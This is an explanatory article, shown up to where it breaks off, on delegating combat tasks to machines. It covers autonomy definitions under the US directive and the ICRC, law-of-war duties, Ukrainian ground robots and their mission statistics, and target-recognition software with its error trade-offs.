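# Human control over autonomous weapons and the delegation of combat tasks to machines

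## What does it mean to delegate a combat task to a machine?

Delegating a combat task means giving a machine one part of the work of fighting, and it matters a great deal which part. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The land mine is an old and simple example. It explodes under whatever presses on it, and the soldier who buried it may have left the area years before. Most of the machines that have recently taken over soldiers' work do something narrower, such as searching drone video for vehicles or guiding a missile to a tank that a gunner has chosen.

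Autonomy describes a weapon's individual functions, and only loosely the whole weapon. A small attack drone may keep itself level and steer around trees while its pilot, watching the video, chooses the vehicle it will hit. If jamming cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, the drone may track that vehicle with its camera and finish the flight alone, but a person still selected the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, draws the same distinction. Under the definition in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, a weapon is autonomous when it selects the target and applies force without a person's intervention. Navigating by itself or locking on to a target that someone has already defined does not make it autonomous. The definition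 does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is, and a weapon can meet it without containing any artificial intelligence.

### The steps of an engagement

Military doctrines break an attack on a single target into steps. The names vary, but the sequence is roughly find, identify, track, decide, attack, and assess. Suppose an artillery unit is hunting an enemy howitzer hidden in a line of trees.

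To find an enemy howitzer, soldiers can watch live video from a drone, or software can scan the footage from many drones and flag any shape or patch of heat that resembles a gun. A person or a program must then determine whether the object is a howitzer, whether it belongs to the enemy, and whether it is a working gun or a decoy. An image classifier compares the picture with examples from its training and produces a label with a score. An analyst can add what the camera missed, for instance that a friendly battery moved into the same wood last night. Tracking means keeping the target in view as it moves or as the drone circles. This is tedious for people, and machines have done it for decades.

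A commander decides whether to attack, when, and with what, weighing the value of destroying the gun against the risk to anyone living nearby. Software can help by ranking targets, proposing a weapon or estimating how far the blast will reach. It can also remove the commander from this step if the designers have programmed the weapon to fire whenever its sensors register a match. A pilot can then fly the drone to impact, or a missile can home in by itself. Afterwards, somebody has to assess the result. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, while a person judges whether the gun is out of action and whether the strike hurt anyone else.

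A machine can do most of a combat task without the weapon counting as autonomous. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive in force since January 2023, has a separate class of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. The operator only has to choose which individual targets or specific groups of targets to engage, and may do so carefully or by just clicking the first entry on a list drawn up by software.

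An engagement also comes near the end of a longer process. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe the six-phase cycle NATO forces use to choose what to attack. The commander first turns political aims into military tasks. Staff then develop and rank a list of targets, and match a weapon or some non-lethal means to each. Forces then plan and carry out the mission, and assess the result. Governments approve broad sets of targets before the cycle begins. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, much of it far from any weapon, and concludes that the debate should concern autonomous targeting more than autonomous weapons. A machine that shapes the target list can affect who dies without firing a weapon. The six phases fit a planned air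 campaign better than a drone crew in a trench, which may spot a vehicle and strike it within minutes, but that crew still works within limits that other people set earlier.

### Degrees of automation and the loop

Engineers had to divide work between people and machines in cockpits and control rooms long before the current debate about weapons. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely. A homing missile has a high degree of automation in the last stage, because it steers itself, but a low degree in the third, because a gunner chose the target. By contrast, software that recommends targets may gather and analyse a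 great deal of information and suggest an action, but it does not carry the action out.

The model uses a ten-point scale for the choice of action. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option, and at level five it carries out that option if the person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. From level seven upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in what it reports afterwards. At level ten, it ignores the person. If a distracted operator fails to respond in combat, the attack does not happen at level five but goes ahead at level six.

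Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A soldier who used to search for targets and now checks a machine's suggestions can make different mistakes. The researchers therefore proposed that designers judge each degree of automation first by how it affects its users' workload, grasp of the situation and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

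Writers on weapons usually summarise this in three phrases. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after the person has approved that attack. With a person *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself unless the person stops it. With a person *out of the loop*, nobody takes part in the attack after launch. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, used these terms in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. The near equivalents in the US directive are semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and autonomous.

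The two vocabularies don't match exactly. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the American category of autonomous weapons includes supervised ones. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" if it formally has a supervisor who can do so little that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. This correction is reasonable, since a supervisor with half a second to veto an attack can hardly control it. But it makes classification harder, because someone must judge how much supervision is enough, which is the question behind the disputed standard of meaningful human control.

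The American phrase "human judgment over the use of force" also causes confusion. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US legislators, explains that this requirement does not mean a person must be in the loop. A commander can satisfy it by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

News reports often group together three kinds of system. A remotely operated weapon has no crew on board, but a person drives or fires it over a radio or cable link and makes the choices a crew would make. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, though governments and lawyers have argued for years about exactly what that covers.

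The U.S. Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) define autonomous weapons in nearly the same words. The Department counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and attack targets with no further action by "an operator". The 2012 version said "a human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text still defines an operator as a person. The ICRC definition covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention after activation, and it also explains how they do so. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or some other signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit a *target profile*, a general description of the kind of thing it should hit, such as the radar signature of a type of warship.

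The user of an autonomous weapon approves a target description, an area and a period of time, but does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. A person still makes a decision, but it comes earlier and covers a class of possible targets. The ICRC therefore resists describing weapons as making decisions. In its view, a person decides to launch the weapon, and the machine carries out a technical process.

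Under American policy, an operator selects a target by picking out a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not by specifying only a model of tank. A missile that finds its own way to a tank in the chosen formation is semi-autonomous. The classification can depend on tactics as much as on hardware. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch, and the policy counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into an area where they only hoped there were tanks, the missile would be selecting the target.

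| Case | US directive | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Drone under a pilot's control until impact | Remotely operated | Not autonomous |
| Missile that homes on a tank the gunner chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Ship's gun firing automatically under supervision | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Land mine | Outside the directive | Autonomous, though crude |
| Separate software that recommends targets | Outside the directive | Decision support |

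These choices affect even basic statements of fact. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, while the ICRC treats them as already in use. They differ largely because the ICRC counts mines and defensive guns, while the primer means weapons that use computer algorithms to identify a target independently and destroy it. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan writes that there is still no agreement on what the term means.

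### From mines to ship defence guns

By the ICRC's definition, delegation began with mines. Russia laid contact mines in the Baltic in the 1850s, during the Crimean War, and armies later spread land mines in enormous numbers. A land mine's target profile is crude, just weight on a plate or a tug on a wire. A child can match it as easily as a soldier can, even after the war has ended. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines, one kind of autonomous weapon, because of the harm they did to civilians. The 1997 convention prohibits mines that are set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

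Guided weapons were a second line of development. In 1943 Germany introduced torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. From 1980 the US Navy fitted its ships with Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile by itself, because a missile skimming the waves may leave a crew only seconds to respond. Scharre (2023) observes in *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the US directive, that the larger American air-defence systems, Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, also have modes with different amounts of autonomy.

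Apart from mines, navies and armies have kept most of these systems within narrow limits. The systems target missiles, radars and warships, usually in places without civilians. Many are fixed in position, and the ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Errors are still possible, but a gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a warship has few opportunities to hit a civilian by mistake.

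Those bounds are loosening. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive on a target, apply the same principle to attack as well as defence. Developers are adding artificial intelligence to targeting and working on swarms, and the range of possible targets is growing. Supervisors are also moving further from the weapon. According to Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, it required people to be present alongside a supervised defensive weapon, where they could shut it down by hand, but the 2023 version dropped this condition. The risk to civilians depends on the setting as much as on the weapon. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that recognises the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger, with one that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over, even though civilians flee in similar trucks.

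### What the law of war asks of an attacker

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, places its duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. Three of those duties apply to every attack, whatever the weapon.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian property. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A tank meets this test almost anywhere, but a hotel meets it only in some circumstances, such as when troops are lodging there. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for comparing the two, and the same strike may be lawful at night when the street is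 empty but unlawful when it is full. *Precautions* require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

The law also distinguishes between people who may be attacked and people who may not. The enemy may attack a fighter at almost any time, including during a retreat. A civilian is immune from attack except while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief is a lawful target during the theft if it is meant to help the other side, but remains protected if the motive is private profit. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. When there is doubt, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires that a person be treated as a civilian. Nobody may attack a fighter who is *hors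 de combat* (out of the fight) because of surrender, capture, wounds or sickness.

States disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon legally begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when the weapon is activated, because no human assessment can take place after that. On this view, commanders must satisfy themselves before activation that every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, would be lawful. This is far easier when the targets are warships, whose legal status seldom changes between launch and impact, than when they are people, whose status can change within seconds.

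## Can robots move, carry supplies and hold ground?

Most of the work that ground robots (unmanned vehicles on wheels, tracks or legs) do in war involves no targeting. They carry ammunition and water forward, bring wounded soldiers back, and lay or clear mines. People still operate almost all of them remotely. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which turned to these machines partly because it is short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes front-line units at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and sectors where at most twelve fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front.

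### Supplies, wounded soldiers and mines

Trucks can bring supplies as far as distribution points in the rear. From there, Bidochko (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, soldiers move the loads onto pickups, then onto all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry them on foot. Each transfer shrinks the load and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can notice. Russia also flies many first-person-view (FPV) drones near the front, which are small attack aircraft that a pilot steers through the onboard camera. These drones have effectively barred ordinary vehicles from the last stretch of the route, according to Farrell (2026) in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*.

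One of the robots that took over this stretch, the TerMIT, made by the Ukrainian company Tencore, weighs 280 kilograms, carries 300 and travels at up to 10 kilometres an hour. *TerMIT Drone and the Future of Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Ukraine*, by ukrainesarmsmonitor, gives its range as about 10 kilometres on one battery and 20 on two. In practice, trips are slow. One unit sent a TerMIT on 18 sorties in a month and logged 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a trip, according to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Bidochko puts the monthly robot deliveries of another Ukrainian unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade, at 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later, the latter equal to about a thousand full TerMIT loads.

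Robots also evacuate wounded soldiers. In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, commanders judged a route too exposed and too heavily mined for a normal vehicle, so they sent a Bizon robot to collect a wounded soldier. It travelled about 12 kilometres each way, and the trip took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit the robot and the operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. Bidochko also describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him out alive after a 64-kilometre mission.

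Bidochko reasonably considers that exchange justified, since the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly through the same ground. Still, successful rescues are more likely to become known than failed ones, and a Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions drones and rough terrain stop robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. A failed supply run means losing a robot and its cargo, but a failed evacuation may kill the patient. So even when the robot drives itself, somebody has to decide whether a wounded soldier can wait, whether they can survive hours of jolting without a medic, and whether the robot has a better chance of getting them out than a stretcher party.

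Mine clearing is an appealing job for machines because the traditional method puts engineers in front of everyone else. In an opinion piece, *How autonomous tech can make combat engineering safer*, US Army captain Hamilton (2025) argued for investing in autonomous machines to improve safety and efficiency. The US Army has been rehearsing the use of an unmanned vehicle with a line charge, a string of explosives that a rocket throws across a minefield to blast a lane through it. Roaten describes the preparations in *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC*. The vehicle comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. Commanders still choose where to open the lane and must consider who or what is near the explosion.

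Laying mines differs from other delivery jobs because each mine the robot leaves behind is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition. The job can therefore delegate an attack to a machine, even if a person operates the robot remotely throughout and the robot itself selects no targets.

### The mission figures and who counts them

Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* (2026) reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's statement in April 2026 that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Monthly figures in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) add up to about 24,500 missions for January to March. The monthly figure then rises to 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reported the latest count on 8 December, with 31,769 missions in November and 203,019 since January. The November figure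 was only about 1 percent higher than October's, after increases of several thousand a month in the summer, but one month is too little to show that growth has levelled off.

All these numbers come from the Ukrainian state. A unit logs its mission in DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, a government-backed defence innovation cluster, check the result. The unit then earns "e-points", which it can spend on equipment. This gives units a reason both to use robots and to report every trip. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that when the scheme started in December 2025, 82 units registered 4,300 supply missions in two weeks. The Odessa Journal's *Ground robotic systems conduct 24,500 missions on frontline* (2026) puts the total for all of November at a little over 2,900. The robots' work is unlikely to have tripled that fast, so some of the jump must come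 from better record-keeping.

Wider participation explains much of the later growth. *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (Censor.NET, 2026) reports an increase from 117 units in January to 230 in May, and *In six months, the Armed Forces of Ukraine carried out over 50,000* (dev.ua, 2026) specifies that these are units "using and reporting". Dividing missions by units gives about 64 per unit in January and 61 in May, so the average unit did no more with its robots in May than in January. The spread to more units is still a large change in how the army works, but it doesn't show that the machines became more capable.

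Farrell notes that the count also cannot provide a failure rate, because units earn points for successful missions, and that a one-kilometre trip counts the same as a twenty-kilometre trip.

Figures for Russia are less reliable. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compares the claim in its title with the Ukrainian General Staff's tally, which stood at 3,213 for the entire period since 2022. The higher figure may include robots that Russia recovered or that two drone crews each reported. On either figure, Russia is evidently using thousands of ground robots.

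### How a ground robot repositions itself

Suppose a robot standing under trees has to reach a dugout two kilometres away. A remote driver would do nearly all the thinking, but a robot that drives itself has to solve several problems many times a second.

A robot must first work out where it is. A satellite receiver does this easily unless someone jams the signal. If that happens, the robot can estimate its movement from wheel or track rotation and motion sensors, and correct the estimate by matching its surroundings against a map. Small errors accumulate, especially when tracks slip in mud. An error of 1 percent of the distance travelled would put the robot 20 metres off after two kilometres, which is enough to miss a cleared lane through a minefield.

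Next, the robot needs a picture of the ground around it. Cameras help, as does lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional model from them. Off-road, shape alone can be misleading, because tall grass may appear solid in the model even though a robot could push through it, and the surface of a puddle doesn't show how deep it is.

Software then divides the surroundings into patches, gives each a penalty for slope, roughness or the risk of getting stuck, and searches for the path with the lowest total penalty. A separate controller turns that path into steering and speed commands, and corrects the robot when it drifts. *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles* (Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built at Norway's defence research establishment and tested off-road on a Milrem Themis vehicle. The system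 combines perception, planning and path tracking. It uses onboard sensors and local maps, so the vehicle needs neither a preset route nor precise satellite positioning, though navigating without them is harder. A planner of this kind can avoid a ditch, but it can't take account of an enemy observer hidden behind a hedge unless somebody has put that into its map.

The robot also has to respond to new obstacles, such as a crater, a fallen tree or a burnt-out truck. Shelling can make a stored map wrong overnight. The robot has to detect such changes and find a way round, or stop and signal for help.

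A robot needs a communications link to get help from its operator, and every kind of link has a weakness. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, explains that jamming, weather and terrain can interrupt radio. Jamming doesn't affect a fibre-optic cable, but the cable's length limits the robot's range, and blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. Ukrainian crews also use the Starlink satellite network, but the Lowy Institute reports that they still need radio backups and airborne relays.

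When the link fails, the machine follows a rule that a person chose beforehand. It can stop and become a stationary target, go back, perhaps along a track the enemy has already seen, or carry on with nobody watching for what its sensors miss. Tencore's AI Kit, a self-driving add-on, allows a robot to continue along its route or return to base, according to InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026). Any of the three rules may be acceptable when the robot is carrying a crate of water, but stopping could be the worst of them when it is carrying a wounded person.

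### The self-driving missions of late 2026

RAND said in an April 2026 commentary that autonomy in ground robots mostly meant specific aids, such as highlighting enemy positions, and that people still did the driving. By the autumn, this description was no longer entirely accurate.

Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) reports that on 28 October the Lava regiment, a unit of Ukraine's National Guard, announced a supply mission near Kharkiv in which a robot drove itself for about 19 kilometres. The robot covered 93 percent of the 20-kilometre route alone, and the operator took over for the other 1.4 kilometres. h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026) describes the method. A different robot first drove the route and scanned it with lidar to make a 3D model. The supply robot then followed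 the model, using its cameras to detect the road, the verges and any obstacles. The operator could adjust the route and set the speed for particular sections, but did not have to steer continuously.

A month later, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) described a run of almost 20 kilometres prepared in the same way, which may be the same mission. Because the crew did not have to steer, they could watch for mines and Russian drones. Their job changed from steering to keeping watch, as Parasuraman and colleagues would have expected, and keeping watch is also tiring on a long route.

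The Lava robot relied on a scan from another machine, which had to survive the route first, and the scan becomes less useful with every shell that lands on the road. The 93 percent figure also makes the robot seem more independent than it was, because it might have been stranded if the link had been down along those 1.4 kilometres. The mission does show that software can handle long stretches of known road in a combat zone, which is enough for a fair share of supply runs.

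The longest mission by duration became public on 2 December. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that the 429th Achilles Brigade and Tencore had tested the AI Kit in combat, and Katola's *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (2026) puts the route at 17 hours. "World's first" is the maker's description. In an interview published on 11 November, Tencore had said only that an earlier combat mission, run in the summer, was "maybe" the first, and had not named the unit. Lava had already announced its own self-driven mission in October, so which mission came first is uncertain and probably unimportant.

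Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) reports that the module saves over 30 percent of robots, based on a combat unit's statistics. The mechanism is believable, because a robot that keeps moving after it loses contact will not sit in the open until a drone finds it. But the figure became public as Tencore was preparing the module for mass production, and a unit's losses also depend on weather, routes and how many drones the enemy has that month.

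### Guns without soldiers beside them

Combat is a small part of what ground robots do in Ukraine. Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are supply or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat. In *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026), Tencore's co-founder said in a July interview that "a very small number" of the company's robots fight, though the number of combat missions was growing every month.

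In the summer of 2025 a Droid TW 12.7, a robot with a heavy machine gun, defended a contested crossroads for 45 days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), summarising a report in Defense One, describes how drones watched the area continuously while their crews told the robot's remote operator where any approaching Russians were. People therefore found and identified the enemy and made the decisions, while the robot took the place of an infantry team at the crossroads. Batteries and ammunition were the main limits, and a Ukrainian army spokesperson said there was never enough of either. On that evidence, someone must have resupplied the robot during the six weeks or driven it back to be resupplied, so the position depended on more people than the operator.

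The 3rd Army Corps, whose robot it was, claims this was Ukraine's first "fully robotic defensive operation". The Lowy Institute writes more cautiously that a robot "reportedly" held a position for about that long. Outsiders cannot easily judge how hard the Russians attacked or how much aerial drones contributed to the defence. Keeping the enemy off a crossroads with a gun is also holding ground only in the narrowest sense, and is far less than governing a town.

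On 13 April 2026, Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had for the first time taken a Russian position using only aerial drones and ground robots. He said the Russians had surrendered without any Ukrainian infantry taking part. The public evidence is thin. 404 Media's coverage of the claim drew on a Wall Street Journal account of a robot assault in which the Khartiia brigade used 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. The Journal's reporters watched footage supplied by Ukraine that showed Russian FPV drones attacking the robots, one of which fired its machine gun back towards the Russian line. The Journal did not report any surrender. A brigade spokesperson said that troops found Russian bodies when they went in to secure the position.

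If Zelenskyy meant this operation, the two accounts differ on what happened to the defenders. If he meant a different one, it is even less well documented. The claim that it was the first is also questionable, because Bidochko dates a fully robotic operation by Khartiia to late 2024. These claims also depend on what counts as capturing a position. Remote crews can kill defenders or drive them out, but in the Khartiia case soldiers still had to walk in afterwards to find out what was there and hold the position.

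Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported on 6 November that Russian drones had defeated a later attack by 28 armed robots. "Zero soldiers" means that nobody accompanied the machines. Crews elsewhere would still have had to drive remotely operated robots and fire their weapons, and 28 robots would need many operators. Axe plays down the defeat because Ukraine builds tens of thousands of such robots and the next 28 might get through. The argument is reasonable as a point about cost, but the idea that another attack might succeed is a guess, since sending more robots doesn't make each one harder to see from above. The attack also provides little evidence of how the robots would have fared against infantry in a trench, because aerial drones defeated them.

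Armed robots may be more useful in smaller operations. In July 2026, Bidochko writes, the 123rd Brigade sent an unmanned boat to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it released a robot with a machine gun. Ukraine had landed commandos there two years earlier. An operator controlled the robot's gun remotely, and software helped with aiming. A raid like this is much easier for a machine than holding ground, because no force has to stay behind.

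### How much infantry can robots replace?

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has said units that make full use of ground robots could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. RAND warned against reading too much into the April capture. It expects robots to have their greatest effect in support of infantry for the foreseeable future, because self-driving is difficult, communication links fail, and soldiers can climb, jump and wade where wheels and tracks get stuck. The Lowy Institute adds that Ukraine still needs people to clear trenches and buildings.

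These positions are closer than they look, at least on Biletskyi's first figure of 30 percent. Front-line infantry spend much of their effort carrying things. The Lowy Institute calculates that in one month the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots moved as much as 10,000 soldiers could carry at 20 kilograms each. An army that uses robots for this work needs fewer people at the front, even if no robot fires a shot, so supply work alone might allow a 30 percent cut. An 80 percent cut would also require robots to watch, fight and hold positions routinely, and the record so far consists of one long defence, a few assaults with disputed details and a costly failure.

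The saving in personnel is also smaller across the whole army. RAND notes that the robots do not drastically reduce total personnel, because each remotely operated one needs an operator. They do move people out of the most dangerous strip of land, which may matter more to Ukraine than a lower headcount. Self-driving could reduce the number of operators needed if one person could supervise several robots, as the Lava regiment's developers hope. Mission totals can't show whether Biletskyi's first forecast has come true, because they measure trips rather than how many posts soldiers no longer have to fill.

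### When moving becomes part of an attack

Under both the American and the Red Cross definitions, a robot that drives itself to a hedge and then waits for an operator to aim and fire is not an autonomous weapon. The choice of hedge still determines what the gun can reach, which houses lie behind the target, and how much the operator can see before shooting. A sergeant siting a machine gun considers all of this, but software that plans routes based on gentle slopes and good cover includes these factors only if someone has built them in.

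A Russian attempt near Pokrovsk shows how closely the two tasks are linked. Russian soldiers remotely drove a Kurier robot with an automatic grenade launcher onto flat ground, as near as they could get to Ukrainian positions, hoping to fire. A Ukrainian drone crew spotted the robot and destroyed it without waiting to see whether it would fire, according to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025).

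Even an unarmed robot can take part in an attack. During the British Army's Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya, two Gereon tracked robots scouted ahead and fed what they saw directly into the army's digital targeting network. Szondy (2026), in *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*, credits the network with making the targeting cycle ten times faster. Where such a robot parks affects which targets appear on someone's screen.

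Speed also matters when a robot carries explosives, because the situation at the target can change before it arrives. In January 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a robot that carried twelve anti-tank mines into an attack on a building where Russian troops were sheltering. If a person picks the building and the robot steers itself there, the robot resembles a missile homing on a target that a gunner chose, except that a missile arrives in seconds or minutes. At the pace of the Pokrovsk evacuation, about 2 kilometres an hour, a robot would need an hour and a half to cover 3 kilometres. By then the soldiers could have left and a family could have moved in. Meeting the duty to call off an attack when the facts change therefore depends on having a working link to the robot for the whole journey.

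Robots are given self-driving mainly because they can lose the link to their operators. A supply robot that loses contact can still deliver its load to the right dugout, but an armed robot will reach its firing position with nobody able to approve a shot. Its owners can either accept that it cannot fire until contact returns or let it choose and attack targets by itself. Ukrainian officials reject the second option for now, and one told Defense One that this is because children and elderly people still live in the areas where these robots operate. DARPA has experimented with a system in which driving to a better position is part of the attack. Its four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

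## Can machines analyse threats and propose targets?

The machine gun that defended a Ukrainian crossroads for 45 days depended on drone crews, who watched the area and told its operator who was coming. This work, called threat analysis, involves finding out what is in an area, how dangerous it is and what to deal with first. Machines have done parts of it since the early days of radar, and some systems now give commanders a ranked list of targets. Machines are good at finding and sorting objects but much worse at establishing whether an object is an enemy that can lawfully be attacked, often because the sensor data doesn't contain the answer.

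### From a sensor signal to a recommendation

Suppose a radar and a drone are monitoring a road behind the front. The sensors produce only numbers, such as the strength of an echo or the brightness of a pixel. Detection software picks out the readings that differ from the background, which gives it a position but little other information.

Tracking joins successive detections into a path, which is harder when two sensors disagree. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles per hour while a camera-based tracker measures 38. Both readings probably come from one vehicle, seen from different angles and with different delays, but software that fails to match them will display two vehicles.

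Classification means attaching a label to an input, such as an image. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff describe the usual method for images in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. A neural network gives a raw score to every class on its list. A function called softmax then raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives shares that add up to 1. Raw scores of 3 for a missile launcher, 1 for a truck and 0 for a bus become roughly 84, 11 and 4 percent.

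People can easily read too much into these percentages. They must add up to 100, so an object that matches nothing on the list, such as a crane or a grain trailer, still gets a percentage for each category, and one may be high. Classifiers also make more mistakes on pictures unlike the ones they were trained on. A network trained on pictures of exposed vehicles in summer may fail on half-hidden ones in winter.

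The software then ranks the threats by danger and urgency. A missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, arrives in just over a minute. A bomber 100 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second, takes almost seven. The bomber may carry far more explosive, but most crews would deal with the missile first. People choose the formula that weighs danger against urgency, usually long before the attack. The software can then recommend a response, such as which battery should fire and with what, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it.

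### Missed threats and false alarms

Detection and classification both need a threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert. Suppose a satellite photographs an area with 100 missile launchers and 10,000 harmless vehicles that look somewhat like them. With invented but plausible error rates, two settings might give these results:

| Alert when the score exceeds | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are launchers |
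|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 400 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 58% |

If an analyst needs two minutes for each alert, checking them all takes sixteen and a half hours at the lower threshold, and many of the launchers will have moved by then. At the higher threshold it takes four hours, but the system misses 30 launchers. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, an army needs better sensors, better training data or a second source of information.

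The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile wants a low threshold, since a wasted burst of gunfire over open sea does little harm. In a town, the system may flag a family's car by mistake. Lowrance and colleagues consider missed targets the worse problem for the system they describe, because an analyst can re-examine an alert but will not see what the software never flagged. The only remedy they offer is for analysts to spot-check the raw images without cues from the machine.

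### Whether the object is hostile

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding objects in aerial video, detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The journalist Katrina Manson first made the software's role public in a 2026 book.

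In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) retells the account a survivor named Barakat gave to the broadcaster NPR. Barakat and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software still did its task correctly, because it had found a vehicle, but an image from above could not show where the men inside had spent the day.

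Deciding that an object is hostile requires knowing who is using it, where it came from and what its users intend. Sensors can supply some of this information. Hours of video might show a truck leaving an ammunition depot. With electronic "identification friend or foe", a correct reply identifies a friend, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Even certain identification of an enemy soldier doesn't settle whether an attack is legal, because the soldier may be too badly wounded to fight and therefore protected. Some relevant facts also leave no physical trace, like the motive of the weapons thief in the Red Cross example.

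People also misjudge threats, sometimes with good data in front of them. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at the time, and the airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military planes shared.

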